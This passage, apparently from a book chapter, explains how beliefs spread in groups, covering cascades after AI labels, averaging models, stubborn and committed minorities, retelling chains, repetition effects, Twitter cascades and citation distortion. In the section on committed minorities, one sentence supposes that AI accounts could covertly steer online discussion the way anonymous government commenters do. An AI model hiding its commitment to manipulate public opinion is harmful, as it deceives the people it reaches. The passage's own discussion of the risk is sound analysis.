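This can happen without any AI. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that if the best-informed person in a queue decides first, everyone copies her. When she is only slightly better informed than the others, people from the third position onwards would be better off if she were slightly less informed than them, because the second person would then use his own evidence. An AI label is like a well-informed person who decides first in every queue at once.

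### Preserving right answers and correcting wrong ones

If people give the label less weight than one private impression, the early posts still reveal what they think. These posts can overturn a wrong label, but they can also overturn a right one. Lu and colleagues derive the chance that the crowd ends up right in each case:

- if the label is right: q ÷ (1−q+q²)
- if the label is wrong: q² ÷ (1−q+q²)

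| How people treat the label (q = 0.7, a = 0.8) | Crowd right when label is right | Crowd right when label is wrong | Crowd right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Give it less weight than their own impression | 89% | 62% | 83% |

Here the crowd does better by giving the label less weight than it deserves. Following the label is better only if it is right more than about 84.5% of the time. That threshold assumes that following a wrong label is as harmful as overturning a right one. If it does five times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 96%.

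The crowd might even do better without a label. If people break ties using their own evidence, a crowd without a label is right 84% of the time, compared with 80% when everyone follows the label. But if they break ties by tossing a coin, it is right only 75% of the time, so the label helps.

In practice, people act on how accurate they believe the label is. In a simulation with q = 0.7, Lu and colleagues gave a crowd a label that was right only 55% of the time. When people treated it as weak evidence, the crowd was right about 77% of the time. When they trusted it more than their own judgment, the crowd was right only 55% of the time. Distrusting a good label does less harm, because people still use their own information.

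### How people actually weigh the label

Lu and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment to see how much weight people give such labels. In each of 480 sequences, 11 people took turns judging whether a news story was real or fake, after seeing the judgments before theirs. Some groups saw no AI label, some saw one before forming their own impression, and others saw one afterwards.

The AI was right about 75% of the stories, while people's private impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. The AI's label therefore provided as much evidence as about 18 private impressions, and perfectly calibrated participants would always have followed it. Only about 65% of those who went first agreed with it. All 11 people agreed with it in 4% of the groups that saw it early and 12% of those that saw it late.

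On average, people who had already formed an impression gave the label about half as much weight as that impression. This is a more extreme form of the bias towards one's own evidence seen in the urn experiments. They still gave the label as much weight as the judgments of three or four earlier participants. People who saw the label first gave it as much weight as the judgments of about six.

Participants varied widely around the average. Lu and colleagues classified about 46% of them as giving their own impression clearly more weight than the label. About 20% gave the label at least as much weight as their own impression, which is enough for the label alone to start a cascade. The remaining 34% did not fit clearly into either group.

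The label still had a large effect on the groups' majority judgments. The majority was right in 71% of groups when the label was right, but when the label was wrong, it was right in only 33% of the groups that saw the label early and 38% of those that saw it late. Without a label, the majority was right in about 54% of groups. Because the label was usually right, it raised overall accuracy to a little over 60%, but always following it would have given 75%.

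These figures come from one set of 40 stories that people found very hard to judge. Their own impressions were so close to chance that they had little knowledge for the label to suppress. A wrong label could suppress much more on questions that people understand better.

### Showing different people different AI signals

A more accurate label is wrong less often, but people who follow it still can't correct its remaining mistakes. Lu and colleagues therefore simulated a crowd of 60 people (q = 0.7) in which each person saw their own AI signal, with errors independent of the others'.

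This was tested on a mixed crowd, in which 60% of people gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. When everyone saw the same signal from an AI that was 85% accurate, the crowd was right 85% of the time, compared with 99% when people saw separate signals. For an AI that was only 60% accurate, separate signals raised the crowd's accuracy from 77% to 88%.

Giving each person a separate AI signal helped even when everyone trusted the AI too much. People who over-trust their own signal keep reporting it even when the crowd disagrees, so those who come after them keep getting new evidence. When everyone shares a single signal, the same over-trust stops the crowd from learning anything.

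Lu and colleagues also simulated calling in an expert whenever a crowd was slow to settle. A wrong label tends to slow people down because their own impressions contradict it, but by their formulas, at q = 0.7 it delays the cascade by only about half a person on average. There is no delay when people trust the label too much, since they then agree at once. In the mixed crowd with the more accurate AI, slowness triggered a review in only 13% of cases. The chance of correcting a wrong label rose from 19% to 31%, whereas separate signals raised it to 99%.

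The simulated benefit of separate signals depends on their errors being independent, which is hard to arrange. Sixty copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and models from different companies may share many mistakes too. With an error correlation of 0.2, the 60 signals would provide only about as much information as five independent ones.

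## Repeated conversation: averaging, reinforcement and stubborn minorities

In an information cascade, each person speaks once. Neighbours and colleagues usually discuss a subject many times and change their opinions between conversations. Repetition gives a group more chances to pool what its members know, but it also lets the same piece of hearsay reach them more than once.

### DeGroot averaging

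The standard model of repeated conversation is DeGroot averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, a person's new belief is a weighted average of the beliefs she heard in the round before, usually including her own:

p(t+1) = Tp(t)

Here p(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs in round t, and T is a table of weights. Each row of T shows how much weight one listener gives to each person. The weights in a row add up to 1 and never change.

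Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla estimate the concentration of lead in their tap water, in micrograms per litre. Ben talks to Ana and Carla, who don't talk to each other. All three give equal weight to themselves and to each person they talk to, so Ana's row of T is (1/2, 1/2, 0), Ben's is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and Carla's is (0, 1/2, 1/2).

| Round | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 16 | 7 |
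| 1 | 10 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| In the long run | 10 | 10 | 10 |

They end up agreeing on 10, although their original estimates averaged 9. The final belief is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, in which Ben's estimate counts for 3/7 and each woman's for 2/7. These influence weights depend only on T. Ben's influence is the sum, over everyone who listens to him (including himself), of that person's influence multiplied by the weight they give him: (2/7 × 1/2) + (3/7 × 1/3) + (2/7 × 1/2) = 3/7. People gain influence when influential people listen to them. In a network like this one, where attention is mutual and everyone divides it equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people they listen to, including themselves.

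### Counting the same evidence twice

Ben had the right answer after one round. He had heard all three estimates, and his 9 was exactly their average. He then kept averaging and made his answer worse, because half the weight in Ana's new figure of 10 came from his own original estimate of 16. He treated that estimate as new evidence when she repeated it to him.

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". Because of it, a person's influence depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is. In the example, Ben's estimate was no better than the others, but it had more influence because it was repeated through more people.

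Ana could have avoided the mistake if she had known who talks to whom. When Ben moved to 9, she could have worked out that the third estimate was 7, since 4, 16 and 7 average 9, and then stopped. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) cites a proof by DeMarzo and colleagues that rational people in this setting learn the truth in a finite number of rounds. But the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in a real town, where people rarely know where their friends heard something.

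In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) studied how people reason, with 665 Indian villagers and 350 university students in Mexico City. They placed players in networks of seven and gave each a private clue to a question with two possible answers. In each later round, players saw their contacts' latest guesses and guessed again. Players who had already learned which answer most of the original clues favoured had nothing more to learn, yet they responded to changes in their contacts' guesses about 94.5% of the time in India and 60% in Mexico.

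Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned in the fully rational way, while the rest went with the majority of their contacts. Both estimates are rough, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points.

Because players could pass on only a guess, as in a cascade, a group could get stuck on a wrong one. If all the members of a group agree, and each has more contacts inside it than outside, following the majority will never change their minds. In cases where rational players would have abandoned a wrong guess, Indian players in such groups kept it 94.6% of the time, and Mexican players 30.3% of the time.

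### When a large crowd still reaches the truth

Double counting need not make a large crowd's belief inaccurate. It gives some people's estimates more weight than others, but an unevenly weighted average of a million independent estimates can still be very accurate if no single estimate has much weight. Golub and Jackson (2010) give an exact condition in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. They assume that people start with independent estimates that are right on average. The crowd's final belief then approaches the truth as the crowd grows if and only if the influence of its most influential person shrinks towards zero.

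If people's starting errors are independent and equally large, a crowd's effective number of judges is 1 divided by the sum of the squared influence weights. Suppose one person keeps an influence of 0.1 however many people join, and everyone else shares the remaining 0.9 equally. The crowd's consensus can then never be more accurate than the average of 100 independent judges, because 1/0.1² is 100.

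Influence also depends on how much people listen. Imagine a radio presenter to whom every resident gives a weight of 0.1. If the presenter gives the residents' average a weight of 0.9, her influence on the final belief is 10%. If she gives it only 0.1, her influence is 50%, because the general formula is:

influence = weight she receives ÷ (weight she receives + weight she gives to others)

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the town. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that a crowd fails to reach the truth if some small group keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention as the crowd grows. That attention can be indirect, as when residents never hear the presenter but talk to people who do.

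Golub and Jackson's condition only deals with independent errors, so even a perfectly balanced network won't remove a shared error. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) adds that when only some people start with any information, the final belief may reflect only a fraction of it, even in networks that meet the condition. Golub and Jackson also note that how quickly a crowd agrees has nothing to do with whether it is right.

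### One person who never changes her mind

If the presenter gives the residents' views no weight, her influence under the formula is 100%. Suppose the residents all start with the same view, and in each round they give the presenter's view a weight of 0.1 and their own average a weight of 0.9. The gap between their view and hers then shrinks by a tenth every round. About 10% of it is left after 22 rounds (0.9²² ≈ 0.098), and it shrinks towards zero in the long run, so everyone ends up agreeing with her, whether she is right or wrong.

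If the residents give her less weight, they still end up with her view, but it takes longer. At a weight of 0.01, closing 90% of the gap takes about 229 rounds instead of 22.

The result changes if people hold on to some of what they originally thought. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed from DeGroot's, adds this assumption:

next belief = openness × weighted average of beliefs heard + (1 − openness) × original belief

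In *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026), a person with an openness of 0 never changes their view, and a person with an openness of 1 follows DeGroot averaging. If the residents have an openness of 0.8, they could give a weight of 0.2 to their original view, 0.1 to the presenter and 0.7 to one another. Their views stop changing when the presenter's influence balances that of their original view. Because their original view has twice the presenter's weight, they stop 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or one third, of the way towards her view.

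| Rounds | Share of the gap closed, no attachment to original view | Share closed, weight of 0.2 on original view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% |
| 22 | 90% | 33% |
| In the long run | 100% | 33% |

After one round the two groups hold the same opinions, so an experiment that measures the effect of a single conversation can't show which group people resemble. Anyone who multiplies a small measured effect by hundreds of repetitions is assuming that people let go of their original views.

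The assumption also changes what would protect people. If they keep a weight of 0.2 on their original view, cutting the presenter's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces her eventual effect from 33% to about 5%. If they keep no weight on it, the same cut only means she takes longer to win them over.

A rival presenter can have the same effect as the residents' original view. If a second presenter also never updates, argues for what the residents first thought and gets a weight of 0.2, the residents again stop one third of the way towards the first presenter. In more varied networks, people closer to one presenter end up nearer her view. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which adds an AI system to DeGroot averaging, notes that models with stubborn people often end in lasting disagreement.

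### Do people hold on to their original views?

Experiments favour the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people can stay partly attached to their initial opinions. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Francesco Bullo stress that it is the only model of its kind that researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that these experiments validated the model in small and medium-sized groups.

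That supports an answer closer to one third than to complete conversion, at least within one discussion. It is weaker evidence of what people will still believe when the subject comes up again the next week. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) includes a version of the model in which people start each new discussion from the view they held at the end of the last one. The residents would then close a third of the remaining gap each time. Less than 9% of the original gap would be left after six discussions, and they would eventually agree with the presenter.

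So people's attachment to their initial view has to last, and whether it does probably depends on what the view is based on. A resident who kept a laboratory report can reread it after every conversation, but one who had only a vague impression may not remember next month that she ever thought differently.

Other evidence casts doubt on averaging. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, point out that in a weighted average, the further a view is from a person's own, the more it shifts their opinion. One person could therefore move everyone to any position by taking a more extreme one. They propose that people move instead to the weighted median, the view with no more than half of the weight on either side.

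They compared the two rules on data from an online experiment in which groups of six answered questions such as how many dots of a certain colour were in an image. Participants saw one another's answers and could revise their own. The median predicted the revised answers with about half the typical error of an unweighted average of all six answers. Under the median rule, the presenter in the example would have no effect, because the residents already give 90% of their weight to a view they share.

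One stubborn source with a tenth of everyone's attention could therefore bring the whole town round to its view, move it a third of the way or leave it where it was, depending on how people combine what they hear. Judging by the experiments, complete conversion is the least likely of these outcomes over a short period. But guessing the number of dots under time pressure is very different from arguing about a water company for a year, so the exact fractions from the laboratory can't be assumed to hold in the town.

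### Spread that needs several contacts

People may also respond to how many others agree. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* gives the example of someone who thinks none of the jelly beans in a jar are red, then hears five others say they all are. She might well switch to their answer instead of moving part of the way.

Sociologists use the term complex contagion for spread that needs reinforcement from several contacts. A disease is a simple contagion, because one infected person is enough to pass it on, and news often spreads the same way. Joining a protest is more like a complex contagion, because many people will go only if several of their friends do.

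The difference affects which networks spread things best. In a clustered network, a person's contacts mostly know one another, so a disease often reaches people who already have it. A disease spreads further in a random network, which has fewer of these overlapping ties. The overlap can help a complex contagion, because it lets people hear the same thing from several contacts.

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested this with 1,528 people recruited from health websites. He randomly assigned them to clustered or random networks of 98 to 144 people, in which everyone had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In each network he started with one person, whose buddies received a message encouraging them to register for a new health forum. Whenever someone registered, their own buddies received an invitation. Participants had no other way to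 learn of the forum. Each trial ran for three weeks.

Across six pairs of networks, an average of 54% of people registered in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after two invitations than after one, and a third raised the likelihood further, but by less. Invitations beyond the third had no significant effect, though few people received that many.

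Clustering doesn't always help a complex contagion. Suppose that one message persuades someone with probability 0.2, and that if it fails, a message from a second contact persuades her with probability 0.8. Sending both messages to one person produces 0.84 converts on average (1 − 0.8 × 0.2), while sending them to two different people produces only 0.4. Now suppose the first message works with probability 0.5. Sending both messages to one person then produces 0.9 converts on average, while sending one to each of two people produces 1.0. Spreading the messages out now produces more converts, even though the second message is still much more persuasive than the first.

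*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) simulates this trade-off on whole networks, where each convert can go on to persuade others. In most cases, random networks spread a behaviour at least as far as clustered ones, even when reinforcement made people more likely to adopt it. Under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks did better by a margin of 5% in only 22% of cases. When converts stay influential for a long time, clustering helps only if a single contact hardly ever persuades anyone.

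Joining Centola's forum was also a behaviour, and people had a special reason to wait for their friends to join first. Members wrote most of the forum's content, so each new member could make it more useful to the next. With a belief, however, a second friend's agreement is a good reason to change one's mind only if she reached her view independently of the first friend. In a clustered network she often didn't, because both friends talk to the same people. The networks that supply the most reinforcement therefore also tend to supply the least independent evidence, so complex contagion can make double counting worse.

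### How large a committed minority has to be

A committed minority promotes one view and never changes it. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, calculated how large such a group must be to convert everyone else. In their model, each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of her opinions to a random listener. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, he adds it to his own. If he already does, both keep only that opinion. These rules don't change the committed minority, who always hold only A. Everyone else starts with only B.

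A resident who holds only B can thus switch to holding only A after hearing A twice, provided nobody says B to him in between. When few people say A, he usually hears B first and goes back to holding only B. As the minority grows, more people hold both opinions at any moment and sometimes say A themselves, which makes it harder for others to go back. When the minority is just below a threshold of about 9.8% of the population, some 65% of the population still holds only B, but above that threshold A takes over.

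Below the threshold, the time until a takeover grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population a takeover practically never happens. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size.

RPI's *Minority Rules* (2011), the announcement from the researchers' university, presented this as a tipping point for ideas in general. In it, Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the researchers, said that above 10% an idea "spreads like flame", and compared the process with the uprisings then under way in Tunisia and Egypt. The paper, however, limits the model to opinions that people lose little by changing, or that they change without deliberating, so it hardly applies to people turning against a dictator.

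In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a threshold among real people. They put 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner, and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

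In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and a majority of the other participants adopted the new name in all five. With 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% adopted it. In one pair of groups, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

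Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a model in which people remember their last 12 or so meetings and choose the name that would have matched most often. People switch only if they met the new name in at least seven of the 12. If only the confederates use it, the chance of this is about 0.07% when they are 15% of the group and 1.4% when they are 25%. Each person who switches raises the chance for everyone else. The model puts the threshold at 24.3% in large populations, and lower if people have shorter memories. Centola and colleagues stress that they do not expect 25% to be a universal figure, but their results did not fit the 10% threshold.

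### Why beliefs may not tip like conventions

Neither name for a face is more correct than the other. People only need to match what their next partner will type, so a growing minority gives them a good reason to switch. Whether boiling removes lead, however, doesn't depend on how many residents think it does. Someone who knows why boiling doesn't remove lead, or has a test result, can meet believers all week and still have the same reason to disagree with them. In terms of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, she has good reason to keep giving weight to her original view.

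That model has no threshold. Suppose residents keep a weight of 0.2 on their original view and divide the rest evenly among everyone in town, including a committed minority. A minority of 9% would move them 26% of the way towards its view, and one of 11% would move them 31% of the way. The other two models have tipping points because people in them choose between two options and cannot move slightly towards one.

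A committed minority should also be less persuasive to anyone who knows it is committed, because a person who would say the same thing whatever the facts were adds no evidence, just like a post in the middle of a cascade. Listeners will treat that person's repetitions as evidence only if they think she might have said something else, so committed groups have a motive to hide their commitment. Centola and colleagues mention that the Chinese government uses anonymous commenters to steer online discussions, which AI accounts could also do.

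Reasons can also help a minority. One resident with a convincing laboratory report might persuade a whole town without any critical mass, just as one public finding can break a cascade. Some beliefs behave much like conventions because hardly anyone has their own reasons for them. If residents repeat a claim mainly to show which side they are on, their aim is to agree with the others, which makes a tipping point more plausible. Even then, people may start saying what the minority says without believing it. The naming experiment could not distinguish saying from believing, because adopting a name meant only typing it.

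## Which ideas get passed on, and how retelling changes them

People forget parts of what they hear, leave out what seems dull and fill gaps with what they expect. Models of averaging and tipping points don't account for these changes. People tend to lose and alter the same kinds of detail, so retelling can create shared errors even when everyone is trying to be accurate. If their mistakes were independent, someone who heard a story from several people could piece the original together.

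### Chains of retelling

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied retelling with a method like the children's game of telephone. One person read a text and reproduced it from memory, the next did the same with that version, and so on. The best-known text in his 1932 book was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his English participants found strange. They shortened it, left out much of the supernatural part and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, so that canoes became boats and a seal hunt became a fishing trip.

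A story can take several retellings to drift towards what people expect. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment by the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima in which people passed a story along a chain. Some of its details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. The first people in each chain readily passed on the contradictory details, perhaps because they were surprising, but by the end the details that fitted had survived better. An experiment with only one retelling would have suggested that the contradictory details survive better.

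*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) later measured opinions as well as memory, using 15 chains of up to ten people who talked about triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain read press articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed them with the second person in an ordinary conversation, and so on down the chain. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the end, all of them distorted. After the first few people, each piece had about a 20% chance of being lost at every step, so about a third would remain after five more retellings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

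Opinions about the risk survived better than the facts. Negative statements disappeared more slowly than positive ones, so they made up a growing share of what people said. Speakers also tilted the message towards their own view, although this tendency was weak (a correlation of 0.25). Listeners then moved about 45% of the way from their earlier view to the tone of what they had heard:

new perceived risk = old perceived risk + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old perceived risk)

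Suppose a listener rates the risk at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 80% of the opinions she hears are negative. Her rating moves 45% of the way toward 0.8, to about 0.64, and the new rating influences what she tells the next person. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated this process over 50 retellings, even a neutral message usually became strongly one-sided, in the direction the group already leaned. In a group with no leaning, chance alone could shift the message in either direction.

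Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether frightening subjects change more when retold. They ran 14 chains of eight people, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives, in which each person wrote a message to the next. The first person in each chain read articles with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Of the opinions in the messages, 74% were negative for nuclear energy and 65% for food additives. Only the nuclear messages became significantly more negative along the chain.

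At the sixth position, Jagiello and Hills split each chain in two and gave the original articles to one of the two people. Those who received the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for the others, but their messages were not significantly less negative. With only seven chains on each subject, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction in negativity. People who already knew more about a subject passed on less negativity, which suggests that the drift depends partly on how little people know beyond the message they receive.

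People don't always favour bad news. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* reports a game in which players could send their neighbours a "safe" or a "danger" signal before a possible disaster. False reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In a related experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false reassurances also spread further in the first round, but true warnings did better in later rounds. The signals had no vivid details to remember, and players probably learned from experience to take warnings seriously.

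All these chains are simpler than real conversation, where people hear about a subject from several others. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes an experiment in which people passed on information better after learning once from each of two people than twice from the same person. Real networks may therefore preserve more information than a single chain, as long as the sources haven't all lost the same details.

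### Whom people copy

People also choose whom to listen to, and they often copy the majority or people with prestige. In his classic experiments on majorities in the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a question they almost never got wrong alone. When a group working with Asch first gave the same wrong answer aloud, participants agreed with them about 37% of the time. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023 and found a rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers.

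Some of Asch's participants were only avoiding an awkward disagreement, since conformity fell sharply when he let participants write their answers privately. That may be why they followed others so readily, while players in the urn experiments on cascades followed others too little. But anyone listening to the group would hear the same false agreement whether or not its members believed what they said.

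Prestige had a much smaller effect in an experiment by Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), reported in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*. They played two invented creation stories to 163 people in Britain and the United States, one in a high-prestige accent and one in a low-prestige accent, and asked them to retell each. People recalled about 14% of the details. The table shows how the odds of recall changed with the speaker and the type of detail, and how those changes would affect a detail that people would otherwise recall 14% of the time.

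| Feature | Odds multiplied by | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 14% |
| High-prestige accent | 1.16 | 16% |
| Information relevant to survival | 1.86 | 23% |
| Something biologically impossible | 7.56 | 55% |

Social information and negative emotion also had larger effects than the accent. But an accent is a weak sign of prestige, and a famous doctor giving medical advice might have much more influence. The experiment also measured what people remembered rather than what they believed.

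### Repetition makes statements seem truer

Repeating a statement can make it more believable even when the repetition adds no evidence. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements and later rate the truth of a second list, which mixes some of those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali et al., 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the inflated results of small studies, it found that repetition raised ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated above about 64% of new ones.

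The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. This differs from counting one piece of evidence twice, because nobody in these experiments suggests that a second source has confirmed the statement. Knowledge offers limited protection against the effect. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found it among people whose existing views contradicted the claims.

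Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, repeated statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth kept rising, but the second exposure produced the largest increase and later ones added less and less. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found that the effect of repetition was smaller after a month but still present.

Repetition has a smaller effect on belief in news. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.17 standard deviations for headlines, and at 0.10 when people had judged a statement's truth on first reading it, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When people were given some indication at first reading that a statement was false, repetition made them believe it slightly less. Repetition helped true statements about as much as false ones, so both the water company and the people spreading rumours could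 benefit from it.

### True and false stories on Twitter

Experiments can show which details people remember, but not how far a story spreads when people are free to ignore it. In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied this using about 126,000 cascades of true and false stories on Twitter (now X) from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is one original post and all its reposts, whatever people's reasons for sharing it. Six fact-checking organisations had judged whether the stories were true.

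False stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be reposted, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The difference remained when the researchers removed bots from the data. False stories were more novel than true ones, and people expressed more surprise and disgust when replying to them. Reposts of false stories also formed longer chains from person to person, which suggested that they might spread differently from true ones.

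Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021, comparing true and false cascades of the same size because large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones whatever they are about. The differences in shape almost disappeared. They concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", or how readily each share leads to another.

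A small difference in infectiousness can greatly change the total number of shares. If each share leads to 0.8 more on average, a post gets 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 shares in total, counting the original. If each leads to 0.9 more, the total is 10. So the reanalysis doesn't change the main finding that the false stories spread more widely, but it removes the evidence that they spread along a different kind of path.

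The data cover only stories that somebody thought worth checking, so they are weak evidence about routine news. They also don't show what people believed. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people often share news for the same social reasons they gossip, without much concern for whether it is true.

A very small group does most of the sharing of fake news on Twitter. In a 2024 paper, Sahar Baribi-Bartov, Briony Swire-Thompson and Nir Grinberg studied 664,391 registered American voters who used Twitter during the 2020 election. They found that 2,107 of these voters, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to fake news sites, and that their posts reached about 5% of the voters in the sample. Grinberg and other colleagues had earlier found that an even smaller share of users, 0.1%, did about 80% of the sharing during the 2016 election.

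### How a medical claim gained authority

A claim can gain authority in much the same way even among scientists, who have training, time and a professional duty to check their sources. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg mapped the 675 citations among 242 papers that discussed the claim.

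Ten of those papers contained the most important experimental data. Four supported the claim, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported largely the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

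| | Supporting the claim | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with original data | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the 214 citations to those papers | 94% | 6% |
| Citations in the whole network by 2007 | 636 | 21 |
| Citation paths by 2007 | 220,553 | 28 |

A citation path is a chain of citations leading from one paper to another. Paths multiply much faster than citations, because a new paper that cites a well-connected review gains all the paths leading out of that review. Between 1996 and 2007, supporting citations grew sevenfold and supporting paths grew 777-fold. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of all paths, although reviews contain no new data. Greenberg calls this growth without new evidence "amplification".

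Some authors cited contrary evidence as if it supported the claim. One of the six papers found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations led to 7,848 supporting citation paths.

Authors also cited guesses as facts. One early paper proposed that β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the claim that the protein appears before other damage. Researchers gave 37 citations for this idea, nine of them to papers that didn't address the timing. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant applications that relied on the broader belief and found biased or invented support in eight.

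To see how much selective citation mattered, he simulated a network in which authors who cited supporting evidence also cited comparable contrary evidence. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities. He did not test whether the claim was true. His analysis also relied on his own reading of each paper, though a colleague checked 17% of it.

This can happen without deliberate bias. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls that she regularly cited three twin studies showing that genes strongly affect language disorders. For a year or two she forgot to mention a fourth study with very different results, even though she had worked with its authors. Many researchers in Greenberg's network may never have heard of the contrary papers, since no review article mentioned them.

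*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes another case, involving 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily but only twice cited an article questioning the operation. Researchers picked both cases because something looked wrong, so the cases can't show how common the problem is.

### The case that people are hard to fool

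Some researchers think that findings like these make people look more gullible than they are. In 2010, Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued that people have evolved "epistemic vigilance", a set of abilities for checking what others tell them. They reasoned that communication could last only if listeners usually gained from it, and that listeners who believed everything would be so easy to exploit that they would do better not to listen. On their account, people compare claims with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the reasons they hear.

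In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail. For example, in 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that leaflets, calls and visits had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. A long conversation with a chatbot might have a larger effect.

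Mercier also points out that people often don't act on strange beliefs. Many Americans told pollsters they believed a child-abuse ring operated from a pizzeria in Washington. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, while others left bad reviews of the pizzeria.

The philosopher Daniel Williams adds that people often look for claims that serve them. Someone who already dislikes the water company wants good reasons to dislike it, and commentators compete for attention by supplying them. On this view, a falsehood is often popular because its audience already wanted to believe it. Silencing one commentator would achieve little, because the audience would find another.

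This argument explains several of the findings well. If most people reject or ignore false political stories, a few enthusiasts should do most of the sharing, as they did on Twitter. The argument also fits the small effect of a prestigious accent and the finding that listeners moved less than halfway towards what they heard about triclosan. Repetition has little effect on people when they stop to judge whether a statement is true. Ye and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis showing that people can generally tell real news from fake.

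Repetition made climate-sceptical claims seem truer, though not necessarily convincing, even to people who endorse climate science. This effect is harder to explain, because these people have no obvious wish to believe the claims and their existing beliefs should have made them wary.

The citation case only partly fits Williams's account. As he would expect, researchers had careers and grants to gain from supporting a popular hypothesis. But vigilance can't help people weigh evidence they never see. An honest and competent reviewer can leave out six papers without making the review any less plausible. Retelling creates the same difficulty when it removes the doubts and sources a listener would need to check a claim. If the nurse says "I think boiling is enough, but ask the company", and the listener's sister hears only "boiling is enough", the sister has much less reason to be careful.

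### When AI systems retell text to one another

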